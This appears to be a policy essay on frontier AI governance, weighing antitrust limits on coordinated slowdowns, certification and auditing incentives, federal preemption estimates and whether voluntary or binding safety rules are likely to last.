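A rule that costs little to follow can still exclude a competitor if it prohibits the competitor's product. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. A private association writes this code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the steel companies' campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

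A committee of AI companies could do something similar by requiring every developer to be able to cut off a dangerous user. Developers of closed models can do this through their own servers, but developers of open-weight models can't, because people run downloaded copies on their own machines. There may be a good safety reason for the requirement, so excluding a rival does not by itself prove bad intent. But a committee without open-weight developers is less likely to look for a solution that those developers could also use.

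A shortage of approved examiners can also keep companies out. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a political commentator's newsletter, describes a hypothetical system in which only three firms may inspect bridges and the wait for an appointment is nine months, so a startup could run out of money before its inspection. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers' auditors might come from the same small pool of experts as very large developers' licensed verifiers. The bill would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on the verifiers' capacity and on barriers to new ones, which would reveal a shortage but would not increase the number of examiners.

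### When certification helps careful firms

Customers often can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. Suppose they would pay $100 for access to a model from a careful developer and $60 for one from a careless developer. If half the developers are careful, customers who can't tell them apart will pay about $80 for any model, and the careful developers earn nothing extra for their care.

Certification can help customers tell careful developers from careless ones if it costs careless developers much more to obtain. Suppose it costs a careful developer $10 per customer and a careless one $50, because the careless one must first repair its systems. A certificate raises the price a developer can charge from $60 to $100, so only the careful developer gains by getting it. If a lenient verifier lowers the careless developer's cost to $20, both will get certified. Customers will then be unable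 to tell them apart and will go back to paying $80, and the careful developer will have spent $10 per customer for nothing.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to check them. Sites with a rival seal that had stricter requirements were slightly more likely to be trustworthy.

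Embedded evaluators could be a stronger signal than a certificate because they see a developer's daily work. But thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given them all the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Customers can't judge how much an evaluation is worth unless they know what the evaluators were unable to see.

### The claim that frontier rules protect the leaders

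Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the best-known accusation on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for developers to slow down together. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls the leading American developers a "cartel" that uses fear to gain control over everyone else's rules. He does not oppose regulation in general, and Cohere later signed the Paris call.

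Gomez compares the plan with American credit rating. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies for its capital rules without publishing criteria for others to qualify. It recognised four more in the 1980s and early 1990s, but these disappeared in mergers, and by 2000 only the original three remained. Congress set out a procedure for new agencies in 2006, and several have since qualified, but the same three still issue the vast majority of ratings.

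Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, shares some of Gomez's suspicion. He said in September that, in his personal opinion, companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A month earlier he had called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. He thought the greater danger lay in chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

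The claim that frontier rules entrench the leaders assumes that the rules cost newcomers relatively more, that the leaders have undue influence over the rules, and that newcomers would otherwise have become serious competitors. Supporters of thresholds have a good answer to the first assumption, because exempt startups don't pay to comply. Even a covered startup will probably spend far more on chips than on compliance. If it needs $1 billion to train and sell a frontier model, a $10 million compliance cost adds 1%.

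The evidence for the second premise is better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning the Standards Authority themselves. Supporters of open membership reply that a standards body can publish its entry criteria, admit any qualified developer and give independent experts and open-source developers seats on its board, as Hassabis proposed. This would make an outcome like the one in the conduit case less likely. But newcomers may stay small even after they can get in, as happened in credit rating, because customers tend to prefer names they know.

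On the third premise, it is hard to know who would have entered the market without a rule. Studies of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offer some evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall increase in concentration disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

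*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on misusing personal data, so their exit may not have been a loss. Both studies concern a law that applies to almost every company that handles personal data, whereas many startups are exempt from frontier AI rules. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that broad rules can favour large firms than that frontier rules will.

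### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, but treat price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output as illegal without that weighing. An agreement to delay better models could count as restricting output. The law firm thinks developers would be in a better position if they jointly funded safety research but each set its own timetable.

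Good intentions are unlikely to protect an agreement that a court puts in the forbidden category. American engineers once had a professional rule against competitive bidding, which they defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous.

A shared standard carries less risk under competition law if each company is free to exceed it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers were allowed to cooperate on technical questions. AI developers could face the same objection if they agreed not to exceed a minimum safeguard.

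Amodei asked the US government to mediate between developers or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Other requests may have gone further. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

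Several current and former officials think developers can work together on safety without an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break antitrust law. That statement would help a developer warn its rivals about a new way to get around safeguards, but it does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported in 2026 that the government had not yet replaced them.

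Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026. They say the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and several executives can praise an idea without agreeing to carry it out. But successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so even a weak case may make company lawyers cautious.

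Developers can also cooperate without limiting what they produce. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A slowdown required by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each developer would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with its rivals. This is a reason to pursue Amodei's plan through legislation.

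### The $600 billion estimate for preemption

The technology trade group CCIA argues that differing state laws are expensive for the whole country. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that federal preemption of these laws would benefit the federal budget by $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

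About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper government contracts. The group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that preemption would increase professional-services firms' use of it by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 3%, which he applies to $1.3 trillion of federal contracts over ten years.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. He then counts 17.3% of the additional output as tax revenue and credits all of it to preemption. This makes sense only if AI would add nothing to output for ten years under state laws. If preemption were responsible for 5% of AI's contribution, the extra revenue would be about $28 billion.

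Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total benefit at up to $269 billion. In the later estimate, savings on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. Both estimates cover all state AI laws, so neither measures the benefit of preempting frontier laws alone. The $600 billion figure is also not a usable measure of what differences between state laws cost companies. Those differences do cost them money, and Keith reported that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, warned that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

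### How one jurisdiction's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In the de facto form, companies follow an EU rule worldwide because that is cheaper than making a separate European product. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rule.

Suppose following an EU rule everywhere would cost a developer $10 million a year in lost sales outside the EU, while making a separate EU version would cost $30 million. The developer would sell the compliant version everywhere. If the lost sales rose to $50 million, it would make a separate version, provided that it earned more than $30 million in the EU.

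In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast that parts of the AI Act would probably have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large American companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can check the forecast about high-risk systems until the postponed duties for them apply.

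The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. Most leading developers signed the EU's code of practice. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a risk assessment made for Europe can protect users elsewhere too. But most signatories already had safety policies, so the code may have changed their conduct very little. Developers can also treat Europe separately when they consider it worthwhile. Meta refused to sign the code, and had earlier withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, although its main dispute at the time was over privacy law.

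A developer can also satisfy a law with a document separate from its own policy. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The blogger thezvi sees the first as a submission for the law and the second as a reflection of what the company really intends.

Other governments have copied Europe less than the forecast suggested. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk systems. Colorado also followed the high-risk approach but later replaced its act. American frontier laws have borrowed more from California. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, appears to draw on the laws of California, New York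 and Illinois. Rules that spread this way can last longer, because a company that wants to escape them has to defeat them in several places, but federal preemption could remove all the state versions at once.

### Who defends a rule and who attacks it

Carmakers split over emissions rules in 2019, when the first Trump administration was weakening the national limits. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter limits, partly because they had already planned for cleaner cars. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration against California's right to set its own limits. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies that had agreed to California's limits, and closed it in early 2020 without taking action. General Motors changed sides after Biden won the 2020 election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed.

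AI developers may divide in a similar way. Anthropic already complies with SB 53, and Amodei argues in his second essay that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He may believe this for safety reasons, but a strict state law would also cost Anthropic less than it would cost a newcomer starting from nothing. The heads of Cohere and Meta, which are outside the group planning shared standards, both criticised such plans.

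Industry opposition does not always succeed. CCIA asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Still, a law that covers fewer companies gives fewer of them a reason to oppose it, which may be part of the reason SB 53 has so far lasted better than Colorado's act. A threshold that exempts small firms therefore also protects the law. This protection could weaken as more companies grow past $500 million in revenue or as training with 10²⁶ operations becomes cheap, because companies that had no reason to fight the law would then have to pay to comply with it.

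## Which arrangements writers expect to last

Most writers on frontier AI argue for the rules they want and rarely predict which ones will still be in force in ten years. Thomas, for example, explains at length why Congress should create a self-regulatory organisation but hardly discusses how long it would last. Each position below contains some forecast, though readers often have to infer it from the writer's recommendations.

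### Voluntary practice as a trial for law

Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, called voluntary commitments "a crucial stage in a well-established process" that can end in binding rules. He argued that good rules for a new technology are hard to write in advance. His example was America's National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews have sometimes taken more than four years and delayed clean-energy projects. If companies try a practice first, legislators can see whether it works before they require it.

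The rival explanation, substitution, is that companies offer pledges and governments accept them to avoid legislation. This explanation would fail if legislators passed laws anyway, while Wildeford's would fail if they kept leaving proven practices voluntary.

| Voluntary practice | What governments did | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies, from 2023 | California, New York and the EU required similar documents | Entered law |
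| Sharing test results, promised at the White House in July 2023 | Biden made some reporting compulsory that October; Trump revoked his order in 2025 | Became binding, then ended |
| ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard | Colorado's 2024 act let companies use it in their legal defence, but the state replaced the act | Entered law, never applied |
| Codes of conduct for general-purpose models | France, Germany and Italy proposed them in 2023; the EU kept binding duties | Substitution failed |
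| Testing by Britain's institute | Labour promised binding rules in 2024 but had not delivered them by August 2026 | Substitution so far |
| American review of models before release, June 2026 | Trump signed a voluntary version after an early draft made it compulsory | Substitution |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The administration chose a pledge and opposes binding mandates | Substitution so far |

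Company safety policies are the best evidence for Wildeford's view. According to Williams and Freund, they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Wildeford wrote more than seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so he can fairly count the law as a success, although California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill in 2024.

Company policies may explain what the laws contain better than why legislators passed them. Public worry after the release of ChatGPT could have led to both the policies and the laws. In Illinois, company policies only partly came first. Anthropic already had an outsider check its main procedures every year, but the legislature passed its audit requirement months before six companies promised in the White House accord to hire auditors.

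Anthropic's promise to pause, the most demanding practice, did not follow Wildeford's path. The closest legal equivalent, the release bans that legislators in California and New York wanted, never took effect, and Anthropic later withdrew the promise. Google's 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance also never became law, and Google withdrew it in 2025, citing competition and the geopolitical situation.

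The record since 2023 fits Wildeford's account better than the view that pledges substitute for laws, because the EU and three American states legislated despite the pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic already had duties under SB 53 when their executives signed the White House accord. But the company practices that became law were mostly writing and publishing documents. Substitution fits the US federal government and the UK better so far. A pledge can also delay a law and later supply its text. The accord would do both if Congress put off acting because of it and eventually required the same audits.

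### Promises fail without outside force

Critics of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy expect competition to make companies abandon any promise that becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the company's attempt to restrain itself, "The experiment is over." He expected other companies to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He conceded that Anthropic's policy had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and that California and New York had put the idea into law.

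Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted the opposite, saying there was a substantial chance the commitments would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on this, and by April the probability had fallen to about 0%. That was almost inevitable, since Anthropic had already removed the commitment by then.

Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time even though doing so seriously hurt the company. Anthropic came close in November when it delayed its next model, although its policy did not require the delay. The delay fits another of his expectations, that a company is more likely to take a stand today than to keep a promise to take one later.

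Advocates of binding rules often assume that these will last where company promises fail. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. Both proposals would give someone outside the company the power to act, but that doesn't guarantee they would last. Colorado's act was legally binding and still disappeared before it applied. If Illinois dropped its audits before 2028, that would be further evidence against the assumption.

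### Industry bodies under a public agency

Thomas thinks a regulator for AI can last only if it can update its rules without waiting for Congress. He would model it on FINRA, which can put a minor rule change into effect as soon as it publishes the change. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change during that time. Thomas would also fund the AI body from members' fees, so that it would not need money from Congress every year.

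The SEC has worked through such bodies since 1934, and they have survived several scandals. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, for example, FINRA created a whistleblower office. But the survival of these bodies does not show how often similar ones fail. The American accounting profession ran its own system for checking auditors from the late 1970s until 2002, when Congress gave the job to a new board after the Enron scandal. The SEC had supervised that system only loosely, so its end fits Thomas's view that self-regulation needs a strong public agency behind it.

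FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen. He thinks a small group would be easier to watch but admits that each member would have more influence. His forecast would be wrong if members blocked necessary updates or the supervising agency approved whatever they proposed.

Thomas also considers a supervised industry body the most politically viable compromise. He argues that industry needs the support of safety advocates to get federal preemption, and that the advocates cannot get enforceable rules if industry blocks every bill. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contained a similar bargain, but with auditors and licensed verifiers instead of an industry body. Thomas may be right that both sides need a deal, but they may not choose the one he proposes.

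### Private oversight that the law rewards

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball expects competition between private overseers to keep their rules from becoming ever more complex and expensive. Developers could choose to join and would receive protection from lawsuits over misuse if they did. Ball regards that choice as a test of whether his system works better than existing law.

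The scheme depends on the protection being worth more to developers than certification costs. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $8 million a year, and certification costs $5 million. With full protection, it gains $3 million a year by joining. Ball would also let legislators replace full protection with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. If that saved the developer only half of its expected losses, joining would cost $5 million and save $4 million, so the developer would stay out. Ball acknowledges that some companies might not join.

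A disaster could also end the arrangement. If someone used a certified model to kill many people, legislators would face pressure to remove the protection. Ball suggests the protection could stop above a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. California's SB 813 could be an early test, if the signed law kept the legal defence in the original bill.

### Existing law and companies' own controls

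The Trump administration has opposed binding safety mandates, according to National Law Review, and relies on the White House accord and existing law. Mark Zuckerberg, who takes a similar position, publicly opposed the White House's plan for a public-private standards body but signed the accord. Both positions imply that companies will control their models without new compulsory rules, and that courts and prosecutors can deal with the remaining harm.

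Existing law is the most durable part of this position because much of it has been in force for decades. California could sue OpenAI without relying on SB 53. But Ball, who is not enthusiastic about central regulation, thinks punishing misuse after the fact is not enough. He argues that if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to respond to each one, while the developer might face no consequences.

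The self-policing part seems less likely to last. Companies would have to keep paying for controls when rivals may spend less, and the president who obtained their promises leaves office in January 2029. If most signatories still had demanding outside audits in 2030 without a law requiring them, critics of voluntary promises would have been too pessimistic. The administration's forecast would have been wrong if signatories dropped their auditors once the White House lost interest. The administration did not rely on self-policing when it imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026.

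### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

Prediction markets and forecasting sites have put numbers on several questions about American law:

- In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, people bet play money on whether Congress would override at least some state AI laws. They gave this a 38% chance on November 24, 2025. By March 24, 2026, Manifold had it at 24%.
- Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 26% chance on May 9, 2026 that the federal government would impose at least one new safety requirement on private AI companies that year. Trump's June order probably doesn't count, because its review is voluntary.
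- In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd gave a 1% chance of federal legislation regulating AI before 2026. The organisers recorded that it did not happen.

These numbers are weak evidence. The preemption market had 6 traders in November 2025 and 13 in March 2026. The RAND figure is the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, so most of the uncertainty may have been resolved by then.

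A forecasting question can also fail to distinguish a rule that survives from one that ends another way. Manifold has a question on whether Congress will override SB 53 by November 2028. It will resolve "no" if the act survives, but also if California repeals it first. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asked only whether a court would block part of the act. Developers could also ignore a law that neither Congress nor the courts had blocked.

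Analysts have also made forecasts without numbers. In December 2025, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment predicted that the most likely result of Trump's order against state AI laws was a federal incident-reporting system, and that the rest of the order was unlikely to survive in court. He noted that SB 53 lets a federal standard take over. A year later, compulsory federal reporting was still a proposal. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* discusses a bolder prediction, that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would find the ban unconstitutional. Trump instead told federal lawyers to sue the states, so the Court had no such ban to judge.

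Predictions changed after the midterms. Before the vote, LawAI, a legal research group, thought the most likely outcome of negotiations over preemption was no deal. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, called strong AI legislation "much more likely". Democrats were planning many new bills for January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). National Law Review also expects more momentum for safety legislation, but warns that vetoes, the filibuster and disagreements among Democrats could keep many bills from passing before the 2028 election cycle.

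National Law Review is more confident that state laws will last. It considers preemption "far less likely" after the election and expects laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the minimum that companies must meet. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. If they and Jung are right, state laws as a group will become harder to override, though a state can still weaken its own laws.

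WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how the American testing institute's mission has changed and whether recent departures have reduced its capacity and independence. None of these forecasts gives a probability that the institute or the EU AI Act will survive.

### Should the rules last at all?

Some writers doubt that governance arrangements should last while AI changes so fast. Ball designed his scheme for the transition to advanced AI and thinks an "altogether different governance regime" may be needed afterwards. He considers it impossible to predict whether that regime would be broader or much lighter, partly because AI may also transform what governments can do.

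Laws can become outdated much sooner than that. Ball points to reasoning models, which developers train extensively after the first stage. Some earlier thresholds would not have covered these models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate the companies that build such models, because a company is likely to remain a useful legal category for longer than a particular training method.

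Williams and Freund do not expect today's company safety policies to remain adequate, and they warn the industry against settling on one approach too early. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's rewrite, goes further and argues, in Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, that companies don't know enough to choose binding commitments wisely and may regret the ones they make. But a company may also regret a good commitment because it has become expensive. An outside body that had to approve changes could help distinguish such commitments from mistaken ones.

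A sunset clause lets legislators act now without making their mistakes permanent. The transparency and audit duties in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress would have had to look at the evidence again, and members who doubted the rules might have accepted them for a limited time.

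The main objection to sunset clauses is that they let opponents end a law by delaying or blocking its renewal, whereas ending an ordinary law requires passing a repeal. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after it began. If a law needs renewal every three years and has a 70% chance each time, it has a 34% chance of getting through three renewals (0.7³). A law with no sunset clause and a 5% yearly risk of repeal would have a 63% chance of lasting the same nine years (0.95⁹).

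Congress has also renewed temporary laws many times. It repeatedly extended surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act, which security agencies wanted to keep, before letting some lapse in 2020. Audit duties for AI developers would have fewer powerful defenders. The June draft limited the damage from a failed renewal, because its freeze on state laws would have ended at the same time, leaving states free to regulate again.

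Congress could instead make the basic duties permanent and require a regular review of the details. A duty to report dangerous incidents could still make sense in ten years, even if a threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer did. If the review ended without agreement, the old threshold would stay in force, leaving developers with an imperfect rule rather than none.
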